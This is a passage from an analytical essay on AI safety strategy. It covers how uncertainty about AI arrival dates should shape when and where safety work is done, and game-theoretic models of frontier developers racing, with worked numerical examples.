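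Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that the danger came from another kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

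Other kinds of work are more valuable early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent recruiting people, who then recruit others, might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, though Ord was least certain how much this mattered.

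He concluded that the field should spend the next decade mainly on choosing its direction and growing, then move towards research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule it is now time for more direct research.

Ord's argument used a rough central date. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) accounts for uncertainty about the date and gives a reason to do more direct work early. If AI arrives soon, only people already in the field can help, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total than if AI arrives late, after many others have had time to work on its safety.

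His model compares AI that arrives within 20 years, *S* for soon, with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away, *L* for later. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, he expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 100 years of work to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra year adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that the problem will receive before people need the solution. The value of extra work for the soon case, relative to the later one, is

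*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*n*(S)/*n*(L)] × [*r*(L)/*r*(S)].

Here *p* is the probability of each case, and *n* measures how relevant today's work will be, to account for nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work for early arrival was worth about three times as much, even though early arrival was much less likely.

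A second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher as the field grows. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so a small future total is no longer an advantage. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late arrival was worth about one and a half times as much as work for early arrival.

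Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and he leaned weakly towards doing more to prepare for early arrival. The individual estimates varied too much for a firmer conclusion. The first model would have produced about 0.12 using the lowest answer to every question and about 150 using the highest.

The probabilities have changed a lot since then. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ended in 2035, so the dates people now argue about, 2027 or 2035, are both within his early case. If arrival before 2035 is now as likely as arrival in the following five decades, the first ratio rises from 0.22 to 1. With his other medians, the first model then gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour preparing for early arrival. Those medians are probably out of date too, because many more people now work on AI safety, but the direction of the change is clear.

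### Planning for a broad range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Ord applies the same reasoning to current forecasts, including his own, which has a median of 2038 and a very wide range. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that even forecasters known for predicting early dates give broad distributions.

Ord takes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 and divides it by US presidential term. The forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the present term, which ends in January 2029, a 35% chance in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for it would ignore 65% of the probability. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, which raises the chance for the present term but doesn't make the chance of a later arrival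 negligible.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't, because experts find that credible too. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until events are already under way and only hasty, crude responses remain.

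He recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. But he suspects that professionals already working on AI risk may do too much, and may even be betting on early arrival.

A late arrival calls for different plans, partly because the world will have changed. By 2035 the leading companies may be different, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. The public may also have stopped listening to people who warned of transformation by 2027. Ord therefore advises against plans that depend heavily on today's politicians and companies, and against statements that would discredit the field if transformation did not come by a predicted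 year.

Ord uses the example of a book to show how much a long project loses from the risk of arriving too late. A book takes about five years to write, publish and find the readers it needs to have its effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time. Even if its arrival would make the book useless, the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

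The same reasoning gives a simple test for any long project. Let *c* be the chance that AI arrives before the project pays off, and assume that the project is worthless if it does. A long project worth *A* then beats a quick one worth *B* when

(1 − *c*) × *A* > *B*.

If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before the long project is finished, as Ord estimates, that project has to be at least 1.25 times as good as the quick one to be worth choosing. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2030, about four years away, so on his forecast a five-year project had to be more than twice as good. If the chance were 80%, it would have to be five times as good. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

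Ord hesitated before writing his earlier book *The Precipice* because he feared AI might be too close for the book to matter, and he is now glad he wrote it. But transformative AI has not arrived yet, so it has not had the chance to overtake any long project. Earlier successes are therefore weak evidence that a long project started now will be finished in time to be useful.

### The value of the future that effort protects

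The rule is harder to apply when people ask what they would be saving. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very probably have built it. Governments will have adopted little AI, no binding international agreement will exist, and capabilities will probably jump quickly once research is automated. The safety field will have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.

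If automation happens by the end of 2035, today's leaders may have lost their position to other companies, a government project or China. People will have had a decade to get used to AI and to use it in their institutions. The authors expect slower progress after automation, partly because whatever delayed it, such as the difficulty or cost of each improvement, would also slow later improvements.

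They think that by 2045 China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. The safety field would have had almost twenty more years to learn and grow. It might also have access to large amounts of human-level AI labour during the critical period, which would give more time for safety work before much stronger systems arrived.

Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving the future if no takeover happens, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Let *p* and *q* be the chances of avoiding takeover with and without the effort, and let *V*₁ and *V*₀ be the value of a future free of takeover, again with and without the effort. If a future after takeover is worth zero, the total gain is

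*pV*₁ − *qV*₀ = (*p* − *q*)*V*₀ + *p*(*V*₁ − *V*₀).

The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. The futility claim is usually about *p* − *q*, but preventing takeover is worth more when the future that follows is better. If *V*₀ depends on the arrival date, the date for which we can reduce risk the most may not be the best one to work on.

To estimate *V*₀, each author guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that any one of four failures would prevent such a future.

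| Chance of success, given no takeover and success in the rows above | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have enough power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
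| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Value multiplier** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |

MacAskill's multipliers are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks few people have good enough values. This doesn't affect the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratios within each column. Both rate 2035 highest. Avoiding takeover is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Setting aside how likely each date is, work for 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by at least that much more than work for 2035 to be the better choice.

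The value is lower in 2027 mainly because a sudden jump in capability could let a few people seize power. It is lower in 2045 mainly because China is more likely to lead. MacAskill gives the United States a 95% chance of winning the race if AI arrives in 2027, but only 50% if it arrives in 2045, and both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China leads. Such long-range political guesses are a weak basis for choosing between dates. Readers who think an ordinary decent future is worth almost as much as a near-perfect one would also find much smaller differences between the dates.

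Taylor describes several of her figures as "illegible guesses". Her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the published multiplier is 0.14. This does not change her ranking of timelines, but the authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put short timelines first. They initially expected longer timelines to have more valuable futures, but found the question much less clear after doing the calculations. They think the main lesson is conceptual, namely that people should count the value of what they protect as well as the risk they remove.

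### Different advice for researchers and funders

Forethought's note gives different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival. In that case, skilled people would be scarce and there would be no time to train more, so these people could plausibly achieve the extra 30–50% of risk reduction that makes it better to work on early arrival.

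Funders have less reason to focus on early arrival, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. New organisations need years to hire and train staff before they can use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders may also be able to pay for research done by AI systems, which they could expand much faster than a human workforce. For these reasons, funders may do better to focus on dates closer to 2035.

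For people working on trajectory impact, the paper tentatively suggests focusing on dates such as 2045. Their work matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which, according to the paper, is more likely when AI arrives late and institutions have had more time to prepare. But the paper also says the present safety community will probably have less influence over AI projects by then, particularly if governments or China run them, and it leaves open which effect is larger.

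Models also disagree about how fast funders should spend their money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was 3% at most. In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate stayed at or below 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline. The choice of rate may make only a modest difference, since in most cases Cook and Corlouer's best schedule did 5–15% better than spending just the interest.

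### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for Taylor's three value multipliers. Suppose full automation has a 25% chance of arriving around 2027, a 45% chance around 2035 and a 30% chance around 2045. Suppose a given amount of effort would reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if full automation arrives around 2027, 1.0 if around 2035 and 0.6 if around 2045.

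| Arrival | Probability | Risk reduction | Value multiplier | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 1.5 points | 0.21 | 0.079 | 35% |
| 2035 | 45% | 1.0 point | 0.27 | 0.122 | 54% |
| 2045 | 30% | 0.6 points | 0.14 | 0.025 | 11% |

More than half of the expected value comes from 2035, although the effort would reduce risk most in 2027. If the risk reduction in 2027 were 3 points instead of 1.5, the early share would rise to about 52%. MacAskill's multipliers give shares of 30%, 56% and 14% with the original risk reductions, and an early share of 46% with the larger one. In this example, doubling the estimated risk reduction in 2027 changes the early share far more than switching between the two authors' multipliers does.

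The probabilities also matter a great deal. If they were 40%, 40% and 20%, with the original risk reductions and Taylor's multipliers, the early share would be about 50%.

We can use the same table to test one version of the futility claim. If effort achieved nothing in the case where AI arrives in 2027, the original total would fall by 35%, so someone who believed this would still have most of their reasons to work.

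### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

People who favour planning for early arrival argue that their work transfers better to other timelines. A method for testing today's models, or a team that has learned to use it, may still be useful in 2035, but a plan that takes until 2035 to produce results can't help in 2027.

The worked example shows how much transfer this argument needs. Compare early work, which achieves the full 1.5 points in 2027 and a fraction *k* of the later benefits, with long-range work, which achieves all the later benefits but nothing in 2027. On Taylor's multipliers the early work is better if

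0.079 + 0.147*k* > 0.147,

which holds when *k* is above about 0.46. Early work can therefore be the better choice even though 2035 accounts for most of the expected value, provided that it keeps about half its usefulness. Some work will not. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, and the next nine years may change AI as much. Personal ties to the present US administration will lose their value sooner still.

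A second argument is that people can switch from short plans to long ones, but not the other way round. If 2028 passes without transformative AI, a researcher can begin a longer project, but someone halfway through a doctorate in 2027 cannot finish it early. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

Option value is smaller for projects that need many years in sequence. Suppose AI will arrive nine years from now. Someone who spends the first two years on urgent work has seven left, which is enough for a five-year book but not for an eight-year effort to build a new research field. According to Forethought's note, people also lose something by putting off all long-term work. There may never be an obvious moment to switch to it. If the best forecast every year is that AI may be two years away, a person can keep postponing the longer project and never start it.

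Plans for early arrival can also do damage if AI comes late. An organisation might spend all its savings, or stake its reputation on a public warning about a specific year. Such a gamble may still be worthwhile, but the calculation has to include the harm it would do if AI came late, multiplied by the probability of a late arrival.

The third argument is that early arrival is more neglected. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good with their time and money, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, a field becomes two to six times as large in eight years and about 6 to 55 times as large in eighteen. If returns are logarithmic, one person's contribution matters less by roughly the same factors.

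People who invest in growth will have more to use later, so growth is also a reason for patience, as Cotton-Barratt's second model showed. And even if governments and the wider world are ignoring early arrival, most safety researchers may already be planning for it, in which case the next safety researcher might do more good on work that takes longer.

Beliefs about the level of risk can reverse the answer. The earlier log-odds formula showed that a small improvement raises the chance of success, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% if AI comes early and 98% if it comes late. The same gain in log-odds then helps about eight times as much in the early case, because the late case is nearly safe already. If the chances are instead 5% and 50%, it helps about five times as much in the late case. Moderate optimists therefore have a reason to work on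 early arrival. People who think the situation is almost hopeless if AI arrives in the next two years have a reason to work on late arrival, provided that later dates have a real chance.

### Counting decisions instead of deadlines

Most of these calculations treat the arrival of AI as a deadline, after which work has no effect. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, replaces the deadline with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions. Some of those decisions, such as how to use powerful AI after avoiding disaster, may come years after a technical milestone.

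The essay starts with rough numbers from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. It then multiplies the first period by 3 and the last by 1/3, on the grounds that early work is more neglected and that people can aim it more precisely because they know which companies and politicians are involved. After rescaling to 100%, the shares are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest.

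These multipliers are much weaker evidence than the exact percentages suggest. The author adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may be totally wrong. It is therefore useful to work out how wrong they would have to be to change a decision.

The essay's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, which makes a person 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If the arrival date is assumed to be the median, the end of 2033, taking the degree and starting work immediately are equally good, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. With Greenblatt's distribution and no adjustment for leverage, starting work immediately scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and the degree scores 63 (1.4 × (25 + 20)). With leverage included, immediate work scores about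 87 and the degree about 61.

Getting the degree is the worse choice if the early multiplier is above 1.2, because missing the first period then loses more value than the 40% improvement adds later. The author's multiplier of 3 could therefore be far too high without changing the answer. Taylor's lower value for an early future would reduce it to about 2.3, still well above 1.2. The answer changes only for someone who thinks early work has almost no extra leverage, or who expects the degree to help much more than 40%.

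The example also leaves out what happens if the early arrival doesn't happen. The author notes that a degree is a fairly flexible investment because it stays useful across many later arrival dates. Research designed for a distant date is less flexible, because researchers have to guess what AI and the institutions around it will look like by then.

### One person's choice and a field's portfolio

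A person usually cannot devote 35% of a career to preparing for AI that arrives in 2027, 54% to 2035 and 11% to 2045. Half a doctorate, for example, is worth much less than half of a whole one. Individuals mostly have to compare the total value of each option across all the dates, choose one main project, and accept that it may turn out to suit the wrong date.

Diminishing returns give a field a reason to divide its work between early and late arrival. Suppose early arrival has a weight of 40 and late arrival a weight of 60, based on probability, stakes and difficulty but not on how many people work on each case. If returns are logarithmic, the value one more person adds to a case is proportional to its weight divided by the total work it will receive. The field does best when this value is equal for both cases, so 40% of the work should go to early arrival and 60% to late.

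If preparation for early arrival will receive 70% of the work, a newcomer adds 40/70, or about 0.6, by joining it, and 60/30, or 2, by preparing for late arrival. If it will receive only 20%, the newcomer adds 40/20, or 2, by preparing for early arrival and 60/80, or 0.75, by preparing for late arrival. One person can't change the balance much, so the newcomer should work entirely on the neglected side, even though the field as a whole should divide its effort. Two people with the same forecast can therefore be right to make opposite choices if they expect others to divide the work differently.

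People also have reason to choose differently because their skills and positions differ. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that policy work inside AI developers can matter on very short timelines, while US government policy matters on nearly all of them. Work on Chinese domestic policy, building a career and enlarging the safety community matter more on medium and long timelines. An engineer who already works at a frontier developer can affect what happens in 2027. A school-leaver mostly cannot, but may still do more good over a lifetime by training for 2035 than by taking whatever safety job is open now.

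Treating the field's work as a portfolio also keeps people from judging their own work by whether the scenario they prepared for happened. Cotton-Barratt noted that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on an unlikely case when the work will probably look like a waste afterwards. If AI arrives in 2040, the people who prepared for 2027 will still have done work that the field needed someone to do. The same is true of an author whose book comes out too late.

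Funders and career advisers are better placed than individuals to correct the balance of effort, but they would first need to know the current balance. Ord suspects that the field undervalues projects that need five years or more, though he says it is hard to know everything that people are working on. *Timelines to what?* expresses uncertainty about whether the present division is far from the one the leverage-weighted numbers imply. Counting the people and money devoted to preparing for each period would do more to settle that disagreement than another small revision to the forecasts.

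## Models of developers competing to be first

The replacement argument assumes that a developer who spends time on safety loses to one who does not. Economists and AI researchers have used mathematical models of such races to work out when this is true. In most of these models, competition makes development more dangerous, sometimes much more so. But developers rarely abandon safety entirely, and how much they cut back depends on things that people can change.

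### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

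A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The spread of capability, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skimping.

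Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same decision, so we can look for a level of safety that none of them would want to change alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. (The number of rivals makes no difference here. With more of them a team is less likely to be near the front, but there are more teams it might just overtake, and the two effects cancel.) When the cut does turn a loss into a win, the team gets *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*), so the expected gain is

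ε × *se*/μ.

But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

capped at 1, which matches the paper's result. If μ and *e* are both 1, safety is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five, so the chance of disaster is 50% or 80%.

Those are terrible odds, but they don't make caution pointless. Safety falls to zero only if μ is zero, meaning that ability has no effect on who wins. Halving the enmity between five teams doubles their safety to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods in which skimping on safety gives little advantage.

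The race is also bad for the teams themselves. If two teams both chose complete safety, they would slow down by the same amount, so each would still win half the time. There would be no disasters, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

The paper's assumptions also imply what happens if one team alone commits to complete safety, a case the paper does not cover. With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, if the rival changes nothing, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, but the risk of disaster still falls from 50% to about 44%. If the rival sees the commitment and believes it, its best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win without taking as much risk. The risk of disaster then falls to about 12%, and even the careful team is better off than before, with a payoff of 0.33.

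With five teams, one team's caution helps much less. The other four still compete with each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the careful team almost never wins. The risk falls from 80% to 75%, the same as if the careful team had dropped out. In this model, one developer's caution always reduces the danger, but only slightly when the race is crowded.

### Why knowing more can increase the danger

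In the 2013 model, uncertainty about rivals makes a race less reckless, contrary to a common assumption. The model compares teams that know no one's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones because they can do so and still have a good chance of winning. With μ = *e* = 1, a team of capability *x* chooses safety *x*/*n*, so the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so if the top two teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

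The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* = 1, using the paper's formulas.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind, or whether the race is close, has to choose one level of safety for every case. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that real AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that public tests rank the leading models against each other.

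*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports human behaviour that fits the prediction about weak teams, though players in a laboratory game have far less at stake than a company does. But the weaker side does not always take the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that when states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

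The 2013 result also depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their model two states compete, and the chance that the first wins is

e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is capability minus safety, e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity, and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is zero the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the model turns into the earlier one.

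Luck usually makes the race safer, because there is less to gain from cutting corners when a small lead may not decide the winner. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive, above about *m* = 6 in the plotted case. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Complete ignorance was still never more dangerous than private knowledge.

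Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, revealed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close contest, and the Americans sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, but they do show that secrecy and openness can each make a race worse.

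### Rivals that can respond to each other

In the models described so far, each developer chooses once. Real developers can watch each other and change their plans, and the best models from 2026 allow for this.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

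Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. Whether firms race depends on the disaster rate λ that they would face if they did:

| Disaster rate when racing | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
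| λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not a race at full speed in all circumstances |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because each firm has its own profits to protect. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain, by lowering both boundaries.

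In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. In the paper's example with λ = 0.9, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3396 by slowing down, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing, so it races too. Both would earn more if both slowed down. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, also objects to that common description of the AI race.

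The heads of two frontier developers have described their position in much the same way. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and replied "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can stop but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If each learns of the other's stop slowly enough, in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop.

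Better monitoring does not always help, however. When trust is moderate, a firm that can detect somewhat sooner that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

These results are compatible with the danger of knowing too much, because they involve a different kind of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how *capable* their rivals are, so they know when a race is close, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are *doing*, so they can show restraint when their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that can hide its newest models for a time can build a lead before anyone responds, so the longer firms can hide their models, the harder pacing is to sustain. Outside evaluators working inside the companies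 would shorten that time.

One result supports the pessimists. If safety research has already fallen far behind capabilities, the leader in the pacing equilibrium keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime. The model therefore has a kind of point of no return, but only for restraint that firms adopt out of self-interest.

### How much one developer can achieve

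Models with several firms differ on how far rivals respond when one developer slows down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. They put a larger share into speed when there are more of them. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

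The same model supports unilateral caution. If one firm can convince the others that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect. The replacement argument predicts the opposite, but this effect depends on the commitment being credible.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more sceptical of acting alone. He models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the model, racing companies finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to serve the companies' joint interests, would lengthen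 the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. I calculate from his formula for arrival dates that a period of 69 months under the rule means cutting the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to about 0.06%, while total computing power keeps doubling every six months. Halving the share would delay the end of the period by only about four months.

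Even a small slowdown helps in this model. If all three companies take one month longer than they would at racing speed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by about two percentage points. This follows from Gan's assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If safety research taught people nothing, extra months could just prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

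Gan also finds that putting more computing power into safety is a weak substitute for slowing down. If every company raised safety's share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. He therefore expects the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 to have little effect on the pace of development, since it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

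### What the models leave out

None of these models measures the real AI race. They show what follows from stated assumptions, and several of the assumptions favour recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, so every precaution slows a team down. In practice, some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Their race happens once and has one winner. No court or regulator can punish a careless team, and customers and recruits don't react to how a company behaves. Gan's companies do serve customers, but he leaves the benefit of doing so out of their payoffs to isolate the incentive to go faster, so a good reputation cannot help them.

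Such a model can account for laws and reputation by changing what each side gains. If a careless winner had to pay for the harm it caused, it would gain less from cutting corners. In the 2013 formula, anything that makes losing less painful has the same effect as lowering *e*. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for companies to share computing power and data and charges them a fee to cover the extra risk. Companies that expect to use the intermediary again have a reason to deal honestly, because cheating could shut them out of later deals.

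Governments have more at stake than profit, and they can make and enforce agreements that companies cannot. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between a full pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium, depending largely on how big an advantage the winner would have over the loser. RAND, a research institute, concluded from its own model that incentives will favour acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. These conclusions can both be true, because states that disagree about the danger won't see a shared interest in avoiding it. They leave open whether anyone could verify such an agreement.

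Other omissions make the models too optimistic. Most of them, in their basic version, treat only the leader's system as dangerous, but several companies could cause a disaster during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's carelessness to cause a disaster too, both sides took fewer precautions, because each got only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The models also assume that the players understand the game they are in, whereas real companies may misjudge the danger or how close their rivals are.

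Many of the models also take the speed of safety research as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this and its assumption of two identical players among its limitations. Such models can show how competition affects the use of safety research, but not how much a better-funded safety field would achieve.

### Better us than them

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley puts numbers on Amodei's argument for staying in the race, with about an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and about 60% if another company does. He writes that, on those figures, it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

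We can check this by adding some invented numbers. If only careless companies compete, the chance of a good outcome is 60%. Suppose a careful company enters and has a 30% chance of winning. The chance becomes

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%,

a gain of 6 points. But another competitor may speed everyone up, by raising money for the field or showing rivals what works. If that costs 5 points whoever wins, the chance is

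0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 55% = 61%,

and the net gain is only 1 point. In general, taking part helps if

*w* × (*G* − *B*) > *d*,

where *w* is the careful company's chance of winning, *G* and *B* are the chances of a good outcome under a careful and a careless winner, and *d* is the harm done by speeding up the race.

Small errors can reverse the answer. If the careful company is only 10 points safer than its rivals, its entry lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by 2 points. Companies have an interest in overestimating their own care, and pressure from the race may make them less careful after they enter. But if the entrant's example raised its rivals' chance of a good outcome by 3 points, that would add about 2 points to the overall chance.

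The 2013 model suggests how large *d* might be. With μ = *e* = 1, a third team lowers everyone's safety from 50% to 33%, a drop of 17 percentage points. A sixth team lowers it from 20% to 17%, a drop of about 3 points. To make up for the drop, an entrant with a 30% chance of winning would have to be 56 points safer than its rivals if it were the third team, but only 11 points safer if it were the sixth. Joining a small race is therefore much harder to justify than joining a crowded one. Precautions also lower the chance of winning, so an entrant can't assume a high *w* and a high *G* at once.

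For a company already in the race, leaving permanently helps if it improves the odds among the remaining companies by more than *w* × (*G* − *B*). With the figures above, it would have to raise those odds from 60% to more than 66%. A company could be right to stay even if it was wrong to enter, because its exit may do less good than its entry did harm. Its rivals would keep the methods and investors it brought to the field.

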